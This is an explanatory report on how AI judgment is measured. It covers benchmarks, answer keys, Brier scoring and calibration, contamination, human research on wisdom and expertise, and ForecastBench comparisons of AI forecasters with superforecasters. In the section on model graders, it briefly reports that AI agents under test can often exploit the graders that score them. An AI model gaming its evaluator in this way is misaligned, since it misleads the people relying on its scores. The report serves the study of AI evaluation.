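# Measuring judgment in AI: forecasting, historical analogy, precedent and practical wisdom

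## What counts as judgment and how a test can score it

Judgment is the ability to choose or estimate well when the goal, the evidence or the right method is partly unclear. Adding two 900-digit numbers is tedious but requires no judgment, because the sum has one right answer, schools teach the method, and any computer can check the result. Officials at the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, did need judgment in early 2021, when prices were starting to climb after the first year of the pandemic and they had to decide whether to raise interest rates. Congress has told them to pursue both stable prices and high employment, and raising rates would have helped with the first but done some harm to the second. Nobody knew how long the shortages behind the price rises would last, and there was no agreed method for finding out. Comparing the situation with the inflation of the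 1970s suggested acting early, while comparing it with the brief surge after the Second World War suggested waiting.

*Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "ill-defined" for tasks like this, where the goals, constraints or criteria of success are open to interpretation. Handling them well takes several skills that people tend to acquire late. Forecasting means putting a probability on a future event, such as inflation passing 5% within the year. Historical analogy means finding the past case that resembles the present one in the respects that matter. Lawyers and judges weigh precedent when they decide how far an earlier ruling should govern a new dispute. Contextual choice means deciding what to do in a particular situation with particular people, such as whether a nurse who notices a colleague's mistake should report it at once or speak to the colleague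 first.

Judgment also includes knowing when to revise a view. *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (2026) treats an audit that uncovers a new risk as a reason to change a recommendation, but not a user's more insistent repetition of a refused request. The paper also points out that a model can solve a difficult problem correctly and then recommend something indefensible because it overlooked a person the action would affect or a restriction on the use of some information. A high score in mathematics therefore does not show whether a model has good judgment.

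### Why most tests use checkable answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare AI models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact matching (comparing the model's answer with a stored correct one). Only 17.1% used a model grader (a language model that scores other models' answers), and 13.0% used human ratings. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

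Cost explains part of this. A program can compare two strings of text for almost nothing, while free-text answers, as Bean and colleagues note, are more realistic but harder and more expensive to grade. Stored answers also make marking consistent, since two graders with the same answer will give the same mark, while two historians reading the same essay may not. Reinforcement learning also depends on a fast and reliable score. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well.

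Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, generalizes this last point, claiming that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five properties that help: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score tracks the quality of the solution closely, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. Wei says virtually every popular benchmark of the past ten years has the first four. The interest-rate decision of 2021 has hardly any of these properties, because economists still argue about it, its consequences took more than a year to appear, and it happened only once.

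The best models have little left to gain on checkable tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a lower ARC-AGI-3 score, 62.7%, with the organiser's standard scaffold, the program around the model. Some of the checkable tests that remain hard use problems no human has solved. For example, Adamczewski and Bloom collected 68 open conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős*. GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of them on a budget of $300 per problem, and four other models settled none.

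Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between what AI achieves on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Wei's argument predicts such a gap. Measuring it requires scoring the open-ended tasks, and the choice of scoring method can widen or narrow the measured gap.

### Four answer keys

People can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. In one of Wei's examples, a competition math problem becomes trivial to mark once somebody has written down the answer. A test of judgment also needs an answer key, meaning whatever standard the test uses for a good answer. The key can come from later events, experts' choices, a rubric, or the record of what people once decided.

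A hypothetical adviser told the Federal Reserve in early 2021 to raise rates at once, and gave a 70% chance that inflation would be above 5% by the end of the year. The adviser's mark would differ greatly depending on which of the four keys is used.

Judged by later events, the adviser's forecast was good, since inflation did pass 5%. The main advantage of scoring by events is that the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The main weakness is luck, because a single event can't show whether a forecast was careful or careless. Events also can't score the adviser's recommendation, because nobody can observe the economy that would have followed an early rise in rates.

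An expert panel would have scored the adviser lower. Most professional forecasters in early 2021 expected inflation to stay low, so a test that gives credit according to how many experts chose an answer would have given the adviser very little. Such a test is vulnerable to consensus error. Experts in one field read the same journals and learn the same models, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and a better answer loses marks for being unusual. Disagreement within a panel is also informative. Bean and colleagues advise test makers to report who the raters were and how their ratings spread, because an average hides real differences between people.

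A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an open answer. The adviser's memo might earn points for discussing employment, citing an earlier period of inflation and admitting uncertainty, regardless of whether its conclusion is sound. This lets a test maker score reasoning even when no one knows the right decision. But it can also reward style, since a writer can show the signs of careful thought without having thought carefully. *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* makes the similar point that a persuasive justification may have little to do with what produced the decision.

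Model graders make the problem worse, though there are good reasons to use them. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) explains that automatic metrics work only where someone can state the target formally, while language models can grade many open-ended answers at close to human quality and at machine speed. However, *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) cites surveys that found these graders noisy and swayed by an answer's length and its position in a list. Its own experiments test an earlier step, in which language models decide which requirements a program can check and which need a judge. Agreement was nearly perfect on the clear cases, at 0.92 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance, but collapsed on the cases in between. On rules for AI agents, the models were also biased in the same direction, so a larger panel would not have cancelled out their biases. *PentestJudge* (2025), a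 paper on grading AI agents that carry out simulated cyberattacks, adds that model graders are sensitive to the wording of their instructions and that the models under test can often exploit them.

Records of past decisions are plentiful and easy to collect. Courts publish rulings, hospitals keep files and central banks release minutes, and the people who made those decisions had something at stake. But if a test uses those decisions as its answer key, a model earns the highest score by reproducing the mistakes along with the sound decisions. The Federal Reserve, for example, kept rates near zero throughout 2021, so the test would mark a recommendation to raise them that year as wrong. Many economists have since argued that the Federal Reserve waited too long.

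### The Brier score and calibration

Forecasts need a scoring rule of their own, because counting them as right or wrong throws away most of what they contain. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 51% and a forecaster who gave it 99% both count as right. The Brier score keeps the difference. It is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

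(p − y)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Researchers average it over all the questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who gives 0.7 to an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 0.5 to everything scores 0.25.

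Squaring the gap makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. Stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. In general, if the true probability is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for stating a probability p that differs from the true probability q. The term q(1 − q) comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no forecaster can remove it.

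That uncertainty differs from question to question, so average scores can mislead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 50 even-odds questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance, scored so that lower is better. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the even-odds questions, for an average of 0.125. Another has no insight into the rare events but improves on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15, for an average of about 0.1. The second forecaster ranks higher, although predicting rare events may well be the more valuable skill.

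Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often one is right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. To measure calibration, researchers group forecasts with similar probabilities and compare each group's average with the share of events that happened. A forecaster can be well calibrated and know very little, as Paleka and colleagues show with a papal election among 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in a hundred becomes pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster's calibration is worse, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true. But the informed forecaster gets the better (lower) Brier score, about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

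Neither measure removes luck, especially when many questions depend on one event. Suppose every question in a test depends on the same evenly balanced election. An honest forecaster answers 0.5 throughout and is certain to score 0.25. A gambler picks a winner and answers as if the result were known, scoring either 0 or 1. The gambler's expected score is 0.5, which is twice as bad, but if ten gamblers pick sides independently, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one scores a perfect 0. The top-ranked forecaster may therefore be someone who made a bold bet and got lucky. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest who admitted to using this strategy, though they consider it unclear whether language models do the same. They recommend testing over several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that no single event decides the ranking.

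### Contamination and validity

The ideal test of a forecaster uses questions about events that have not happened yet, but the answers can take months or years to arrive, so researchers often ask about past events instead. Those tests can be contaminated, meaning that the questions, answers or later events appear in the model's training data or search results. For example, *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) explains that a model trained on commentary from 2021 and 2022 does not need to infer from a 2021 Federal Reserve statement that inflation is coming, because it can recall that inflation came. Contamination also affects problem-solving benchmarks. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes how OpenAI's GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

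It is difficult to keep later information out of a test that uses past events. Paleka and colleagues ran a web search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020, and the results were full of American politics, although the date gained that association only with the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Sometimes the question itself reveals the answer. If a forecaster is asked in 2025 "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" and knows that the question has already been resolved, the answer must be "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Researchers can't always detect the effect of such leaks by comparing forecasts made with and without a suspect model. For economic series, according to *Reading or Remembering?*, that comparison needs more data than exist.

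A clean test may still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named after. The Yale Review describes a neural network that was highly accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often had a ruler in them. Despite the network's high score, the test had low construct validity as a measure of diagnosis. To assess construct validity, psychologists check whether a test's scores agree with those of other tests of the same quality and agree less with those of tests of different qualities. These two criteria go back to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies them to AI benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any evidence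 of construct validity.

Judgment is hard to validate in this way because there are few established tests to compare a new one with. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that existing benchmarks heavily favour abilities that AI has already mastered. They list metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and cognitive flexibility among the abilities that remain largely unmeasured. Using tests made for people is risky because they were designed for test-takers who have not memorised thousands of books.

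Incremental validity is how much adding a score improves the prediction of an outcome over using existing scores alone. If an employer already gives applicants an intelligence test, a new test of judgment has incremental validity only if adding it better predicts who will do the job well. Likewise, a test for AI models might measure judgment accurately and still add nothing for someone choosing between them, if scores in mathematics and coding already predict which model gives better advice.

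## How judgment develops in people and when experience fails to teach it

People seem to become skilled at well-defined problems earlier in life than they develop good judgment. Gignac (2025), in *Worried about turning 60?*, notes that mathematicians often make their most important contributions by their mid-thirties and that chess champions are rarely at their best after 40, whereas people in their fifties and early sixties hold many of the most demanding jobs in politics and business. If judgment matures late because of how any learner, human or model, has to acquire it, a model could be excellent at mathematics and still have poor judgment, so it would be worth testing judgment separately. But the ages of leaders are weak evidence that judgment matures late, because reaching the top of an organisation takes decades whether or not a person's judgment improves.

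### Abilities that peak at different ages

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on earlier knowledge, such as working out the next shape in a sequence. Crystallised intelligence is accumulated knowledge, such as vocabulary and general facts. Psychologists traditionally thought that fluid intelligence peaks at around 20 and then slowly declines, while crystallised intelligence keeps growing well into middle age.

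Hartshorne and Germine (2015), in *When does cognitive functioning peak?*, found that different mental abilities peak at different ages. In decades-old results from standard IQ and memory tests, which cover about 30 tasks, they found no common peak even among the tasks that supposedly measure fluid intelligence. Those samples were smaller than they wanted, so they also gave short online tests to 48,537 people. According to MIT News, in *The rise and fall of cognitive skills*, processing speed peaked at 18 or 19. Short-term memory improved until about 25 and began to fall at around 35. The ability to read other people's emotions peaked in the 40s or 50s, and vocabulary in the late 60s or early 70s.

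In the old IQ data, vocabulary peaked in the late 40s, about 20 years earlier than in the online data. Hartshorne and Germine suspect the peak now comes later because people get more education and read more at work. If they are right, the peak depends on how long people keep learning words, within a limit set by biology. Another possibility is that 70-year-olds who volunteer for online word games are unusually good with words. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* analyses the published norms for the newest edition of the main adult IQ test, in which verbal comprehension peaks at ages 45 to 54 and changes little until the early 70s.

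Gignac and Zajenkowski (2025) tried to measure something closer to judgment than vocabulary or processing speed by combining 16 traits, including reasoning, knowledge, personality, financial literacy, moral reasoning and resistance to cognitive biases. They drew the age trend for each trait from existing studies (ten, according to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Longevity Literacy*), put the trends on one scale, and took a weighted average. The combined score peaked between 55 and 60 and fell noticeably after 65.

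How scores on the index change with age depends partly on the weights. Petrova (2026), in *When do humans reach their psychological peak?*, describes two versions. One gives 55% of the weight to conventional intelligence tests and the rest to core personality traits, and 85-year-olds score far below 18-year-olds on it. The other includes skills such as financial literacy and moral reasoning, and the two groups score about the same. Both versions still peak in late midlife. But much of the rise comes from people growing calmer and more conscientious, and the analysis didn't test whether anyone made good decisions. The traits closest to judgment also change in opposite directions with age. Older adults are better at abandoning a failing project despite the money already spent on it, but worse at noticing that the rules of a task have changed. Gignac and Zajenkowski suggest that the best candidates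 for high-stakes decision-making are unlikely to be under 40 or over 65, but an index of this kind is limited evidence for that conclusion.

Most of these data also compare people of different ages at one moment, so a gap between 30-year-olds and 70-year-olds may reflect schooling as much as ageing. *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories* followed the same 14,389 people, in three cohorts, over time. Abilities such as attention and language began to decline in the early 30s and memory only after 50, a different order from the one Hartshorne and Germine found. The finding that different abilities peak at different times is much better established than the exact ages, which depend heavily on the test and the method.

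### Whether people grow wiser with age

Psychologists who study wisdom have tested the claim about judgment more directly. In *Reasoning about social conflicts improves into old age*, Grossmann, Na and colleagues (2010) asked people to read stories about conflicts between groups and between individuals and predict how the conflicts would unfold. HealthDay (2010) reports a sample of 247 people in three age groups (25 to 40, 41 to 59, and 60 and over). The researchers scored the reasoning, not the accuracy of the predictions. The oldest group more often considered several perspectives, allowed for compromise and admitted the limits of what they knew, although their fluid intelligence was lower. The paper recommends older people for key roles in legal decisions, counselling and negotiation.

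Paul Baltes and colleagues in Berlin had found, by contrast, that wisdom scores differed little by age across most of adulthood. They asked people to think aloud about invented dilemmas, such as what to say to a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married immediately, and trained raters scored the answers for wisdom. In a 1990 study that Knowable Magazine describes in *What is wisdom, and can it be taught?*, wise answers were equally common among young, middle-aged and older adults. When the group combined four of its studies, covering 533 people aged 20 to 89, average scores were flat from about 25 to 75. Most of the improvement came between 15 and 25.

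Culture may explain part of the disagreement. Grossmann, Karasawa and colleagues (2012), in *Aging and Wisdom*, repeated the conflict-story test with 411 people in Michigan and Tokyo. Among the Americans, wise reasoning rose with age, with a correlation of 0.53 for conflicts between groups and 0.24 for conflicts between individuals. Among the Japanese, both correlations were close to zero, and younger Japanese people already reasoned more wisely than younger Americans. The researchers suggest that Japanese people learn early to prevent conflict, while Americans experience more of it and keep learning from it. The study didn't test that explanation, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general law that wisdom comes with age. Older people talked more and longer answers earned higher marks, so the researchers had to remove the effect of length before comparing ages. Length could bias the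 scoring of other open answers too, including by model graders, which also favor long answers.

In *The Ontogenetic Course and Multicomponent Nature of Wise Reasoning*, Darboh (2023) combined 52 studies and found that age had an average effect on wisdom of 0.13, on a scale where researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. The effect was larger on tests of insight into life in general, which mostly use other people's problems, than on measures of insight into oneself. But when Darboh gave the Berlin dilemmas to 344 younger and older adults, the two groups did equally well. Dong, Weststrate and Fournier reviewed thirty years of research and found an almost negligible increase with age and a decline in old age.

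How people have spent their time seems to matter more than their age. The Berlin group found that clinical psychologists gave wiser answers than similarly educated people in other professions, though they still averaged only 3.8 on a seven-point scale. In one analysis, profession predicted scores better than intelligence or personality did. People from other walks of life whom a panel of journalists had nominated as wise did about as well as the psychologists, which counts against the suspicion that the psychologists did well because other psychologists had written the criteria.

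### What practice teaches

In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. The master's advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random, though later experiments found that masters keep a small advantage even then. The master's memory was ordinary, but years of play had taught the master to see familiar groups of pieces as single units, each of which brought suitable moves to mind. Simon later described intuition in general as this kind of recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up a memory that supplies the answer.

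On this account, expertise takes a long time because there are many patterns to learn. Anders Ericsson argued that the kind of practice matters as much as the amount. Deliberate practice, in his sense, means working on a specific weakness with a task designed for it and getting feedback on each attempt, usually from a teacher. In 1993 Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer compared violin students at a Berlin academy. By the age of 18, the best had practised an average of 7,410 hours, the good ones 5,301, and those training to be music teachers 3,420. The study is the main source of the popular idea that expertise takes 10,000 hours.

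Later work found a much smaller effect. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) combined 88 studies and found that deliberate practice explained 26% of the differences in performance between people in games, 21% in music and 18% in sport, but only 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. Ericsson objected that many of these studies had counted activities with no teacher and no feedback, a fair complaint about the studies of professions in particular. But the meta-analysis also grouped activities by how predictable they are. Practice explained 24% of the differences in highly predictable activities such as running, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency. Judgment, as this report uses the word, mostly involves unpredictable activities.

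### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposite positions on whether experts' intuitions deserve trust, and in 2009 they published a joint paper on the question. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often choose a good course of action without consciously comparing options. One commander ordered his crew out of a burning house because something felt wrong, moments before the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement, and he had noticed, without knowing why it mattered, that the room was too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training by watching groups of them work through an obstacle course with no appointed leader. The assessors felt sure of their predictions, but follow-up reports showed that the predictions were nearly worthless.

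Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions that separate these cases. The first is a regular environment, in which the cues a person can observe have a stable relationship to what happens next. Poker is regular in this sense despite involving a great deal of luck, because the odds are stable and a player can learn them. The second is an adequate opportunity to learn these regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fires follow physical laws, and a fire commander finds out within minutes whether a guess was right. A short group exercise contains few reliable signs of how a candidate will lead soldiers, and the assessor learns the result months later, if at all.

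Confidence is a poor guide to which situation an expert is in, because people find a coherent story convincing whether or not the cues behind it are valid. Both situations can also occur within one profession. A psychotherapist sees immediately how a patient reacts to a remark but may never learn how the patient is doing five years later, so the therapist's sense of what to say next deserves more trust than their prognosis.

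James Shanteau had reached a similar view in 1992 by sorting professions according to what earlier studies said about their experts. Weather forecasters, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, grain inspectors and accountants did well. Clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, parole officers, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers did badly, and nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both groups. Experts in the successful fields mostly judge things, face similar cases repeatedly, and find out when they are wrong. Those in the unsuccessful fields mostly predict human behaviour, in varied cases and with little feedback. Because these features occur together, the list can't isolate the effect of feedback. How well a profession does also depends heavily on how its judgment is scored. Clinical psychologists beat other professionals in the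 Berlin wisdom interviews, where raters judged their reasoning, but did badly in the studies Shanteau used, which largely measured whether their judgments were accurate and consistent.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from prompt and clear feedback. Robin Hogarth describes a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician felt each patient's tongue without washing hands between patients, and the predictions kept coming true because the examination itself was spreading the disease. Hogarth calls such an environment "wicked", and calls an environment "kind" when its feedback is an accurate guide to the situations a person will face. Missing feedback can mislead people too. A manager who hires only applicants with a confident handshake never finds out how the others would have done, so thirty years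 of successful hires may strengthen the manager's belief in handshakes even if they don't predict performance.

An official setting interest rates in 2021 was in a difficult position by all these standards. The United States had not had a comparable surge of inflation since the early 1980s, so even a long career offered almost no relevant cases. Feedback on each decision was also slow and mixed with the effects of other changes in the economy.

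### Tetlock's study of political experts

Philip Tetlock ran the largest test of experts in such conditions. In the 1980s, he noticed that highly regarded analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and began collecting predictions that he could check against events (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). His 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, covers 82,361 forecasts made over nearly two decades by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living.

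For a typical question, experts gave a probability to each of three possible futures, such as a country's growth rate rising, falling or staying about the same. Tetlock scored the forecasts for calibration and for discrimination, meaning how well an expert separated events that happened from those that did not. He compared the experts with simple rules. One rule gave each option a probability of one third, which matches what a chimpanzee throwing darts would achieve on average. Others were based on how often each outcome had occurred in the past, or on the most recent trend continuing. Tetlock also used formal statistical models where enough data existed.

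The experts' forecasts were barely more accurate than random guessing. Rules that extended recent trends did better, and statistical models did better still. Specialists were no more accurate in their own field than well-informed people from other fields, though both groups clearly beat undergraduates who had read only a short briefing. Some knowledge therefore helped a good deal, but a career of specializing added very little. The experts whom journalists called most often were, if anything, less accurate than the rest. Style of thinking mattered more than credentials or political views. People who drew on many ideas and qualified their conclusions did better than people who explained everything with one big idea.

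Tetlock's interviews suggest why the experts had not learned more from their mistakes. When a forecast failed, they said that it had almost come true, that it would still come true later, or that an unforeseeable event had prevented it. Many also remembered their original forecasts as more accurate than they had been. Such excuses are much easier to make for a failed five-year political forecast than for a fire commander's failure to predict that a floor would collapse.

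Tetlock's results don't show that political expertise is worthless. He left out questions that were too easy, which gave the experts fewer chances to do well, and they predicted the near future more accurately than events several years away. Forecasting is also only one of the things experts do, and someone who can't predict a coup may still know whom to contact when it happens. Some participants were consistently better than others, which led Tetlock to look for the people now known as superforecasters.

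### Three meanings of "late"

The claim that judgment matures late combines three ideas that have different consequences for AI. Judgment may peak late in life, require a lot of experience, or depend on feedback that takes a long time to arrive.

Peak age is the least useful of these for thinking about models, because a skill's late arrival in people is no evidence that it will be hard for AI. A model has no ageing brain and no career, and it can acquire skills in the reverse of the human order. Vocabulary peaks last in Hartshorne and Germine's data because a person needs decades to read enough. A language model is trained on more text than any person could read, so a large vocabulary is one of the first things it acquires.

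Models can get some human experience from written records. Historians, judges, doctors and diplomats have written down far more cases than any of them could live through, and a model can learn patterns from all of these cases at once. For a rare event such as a surge of inflation, this gives the model an advantage over an official who has seen one or none. But the records are incomplete. The fire commander could not have written down the cue that saved the crew, because the commander did not know what it was. Memoirs and case reports also describe the decisions people took and seldom the ones they rejected, which is the hiring manager's problem on a larger scale. And more reading helps only where the past contains useful patterns. Tetlock's specialists had read far more about their countries than the other experts had, and gained almost nothing from it.

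Delayed feedback comes from the environment rather than the learner, so it affects a model as much as a person. It matters most for reinforcement learning, which depends on checkable rewards. Wei's conditions for a task to be easy to train on include that answers can be checked quickly and that scores closely track quality. Kahneman and Klein require nearly the same conditions before they trust a human expert. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on the tasks where people also develop reliable intuition, and a model trained this way should improve faster at programming than at setting interest rates.

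Trainers can avoid the delay in feedback for some kinds of judgment. If a model's training data end in 2024, it can forecast the events of 2025 and be scored at once, because they have already happened. People can't practise this way on events they already know about. A model can also make far more forecasts than Tetlock's experts did, and it has no chance to excuse a miss as almost right. Forecasting should therefore be one of the first kinds of judgment to improve with training, and Harford reports that the best specialised AI systems are now about as accurate as superforecasters. This method doesn't work for advice, because there is no record of what would have happened if, for example, the Federal Reserve had acted a year earlier.

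A sceptic can reasonably reply that nothing in this section transfers to AI, because all the evidence comes from people, who learn slowly, forget, protect their reputations and see only a few thousand cases in their own field. Tetlock's experts may have failed because of those limits rather than because politics is unpredictable, and the success of the statistical models suggests that the experts missed some patterns. Kahneman and Klein noted that simple formulas often beat experts where cues are weak, because formulas apply those cues more consistently than people do. A model might also learn habits from mathematics and programming, such as checking an assumption or considering an alternative, that improve its judgment on tasks nobody can score. If so, the delay would matter much less than the comparison with people implies.

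The opposite objection is that reading about experience is no substitute for having it. On this view, a model that has read a million accounts of illness has only the part of the experience that people could put into words. In Knowable Magazine, the psychologist Judith Glück says that people gain wisdom from experience only if they can, among other things, reflect on it, regulate their emotions and empathise with others. Many people go through serious illness or become parents without growing much wiser. Glück does not regard personal experience as the only route to wisdom, however, and is studying whether people can become wiser through the simulated lives of video game characters.

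The sceptic is right about peak age, and probably right that human learning curves say little about how much data a model needs. The argument about feedback is harder to dismiss, because it is based on how developers train models and would hold even if human psychology were entirely different. But we can't use it to predict how far skill learned on checkable tasks spreads to other tasks. The spread is modest in people, for whom Darboh's analysis found only a weak positive correlation between fluid intelligence and wisdom scores. For models, we have to measure the spread by testing judgment directly.

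## Forecasting tournaments between AI systems and skilled people

Tetlock's search for people who forecast consistently well became the Good Judgment Project. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, opened a four-year tournament in which university teams competed to predict world events such as elections, wars and currency movements. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore recruited thousands of volunteers, who estimated probabilities for hundreds of questions and revised them as news came in. After each year the researchers named the most accurate 2% superforecasters.

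About 70% of the superforecasters kept their place in the top 2% from one year to the next. Any ranking of thousands of people has a top 2%, even if everyone is guessing, but lucky guessers would have fallen back towards the average the following year. The researchers also randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in teams. The teams, whose members shared information and challenged each other's reasoning, were more accurate. The researchers put the superforecasters in teams of their own.

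AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* expresses the scores as levels of confidence and accuracy. A forecaster who always gave 80% confidence and was right 80% of the time would have finished around the middle of the field. Matching the best superforecasters would have required 93% for both.

Two organisations that grew out of this work now disagree about how AI compares with superforecasters. Good Judgment is a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock co-founded, studies forecasting methods and runs ForecastBench, the main benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters.

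### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks, ForecastBench publishes 500 yes-or-no questions about future events. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe the process in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025). Half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in templates from public statistics. One was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later, and another was whether riots in the Philippines would become more frequent than their average over the past year. The other half are market questions, which come from platforms where people bet on events or post probabilities. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025, and another was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

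A program checks every night for new outcomes and updates the leaderboard. This works well for the question about the swimming record but badly for the one about Mars, which may take years to resolve. *ForecastBench* (2025), a set of conference slides by the benchmark's team, describes a stopgap in which the program scores each market forecast against the crowd's current probability until the real answer is known. Until then, a system that disagrees with the crowd loses marks, even if it later turns out to be right.

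The final score gives equal weight to the two kinds of question. A new system joins the main leaderboard only after 50 days, because Bastani and colleagues found that estimates of a system's accuracy are unreliable before then. The institute keeps one leaderboard for models with no extra tools and another, the tournament leaderboard, for systems with any scaffold their makers choose. The comparison with superforecasters mostly concerns the tournament leaderboard.

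Raw Brier scores would be unfair because systems that enter at different times answer different questions, some of them much less predictable than others. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty. On dataset questions it uses a statistical model that splits each score into parts:

score = forecaster's general accuracy + difficulty of the question + chance

The model estimates the first two parts from all the forecasts at once. If nearly everyone does badly on a question, the question is treated as hard, and a bad score on it counts little against a forecaster. On market questions, the market's own Brier score sets the difficulty. For example, if the market gave an event a 90% chance and it did not happen, the market scored 0.81, so the same score counts little against a forecaster who also gave 90%.

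The adjustment also makes it possible to compare today's AI systems with the human baseline. Superforecasters and members of the public answered ForecastBench questions once, in July 2024, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions. The comparison on dataset questions therefore uses older models that answered both sets. In an invented example, if superforecasters beat an older model by 0.04 in 2024, and GPT-4.5 beats the same model by 0.02 a year later, then superforecasters would be expected to beat GPT-4.5 by 0.02. This assumes that the older model's accuracy has not changed. If, for instance, a model without access to news gets worse as its knowledge goes out of date, the newer models would look better than they are.

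The human baseline is also small. It contains 521 dataset questions but only 57 resolved market questions, according to *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis of the leaderboard. The two kinds have equal weight as groups, so each market question counts about nine times as much as a dataset question, and a few surprising outcomes among the 57 could noticeably change the superforecasters' score.

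### From a clear gap to likely parity

*ForecastBench* (2024) found that the best models did worse than both superforecasters and the median forecast of the general public, which ranked second. By October 2025 the public had fallen to 22nd, but superforecasters were still first, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against GPT-4.5's 0.101. Superforecasters had 68% less error than someone answering 50% to every question would have, and GPT-4.5 had 60% less.

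Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. From that trend, they projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. They warned that progress might slow near the top. They also thought their results probably understated AI's ability, since the models they tested had simple prompts and no access to news. However, much of GPT-4.5's score on market questions came from copying the market prices in its prompt.

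A month later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) claimed that a system with access to news had already matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, but the Forecasting Research Institute's own leaderboard did not yet show parity. In the institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, from early 2026, superforecasters led with a score of 0.086 (lower is better). xAI's Grok 4.20 and an ensemble from the forecasting company Cassi were in second place with 0.103. The superforecasters' score had risen from 0.081 although they had made no new forecasts. *The Copier Line* explains that their published score can change when the institute rescales the leaderboard, so only scores published on the same date are comparable.

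Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that in April superforecasters were still well ahead of AI systems on market questions, by 80.3% to 75.8% on the Brier Index. According to Epoch AI, 100% on this index is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July the institute announced the overall result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system was the best of the AI entries and the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. It splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning before giving a final probability. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions,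 17 AI entries ranked above superforecasters.

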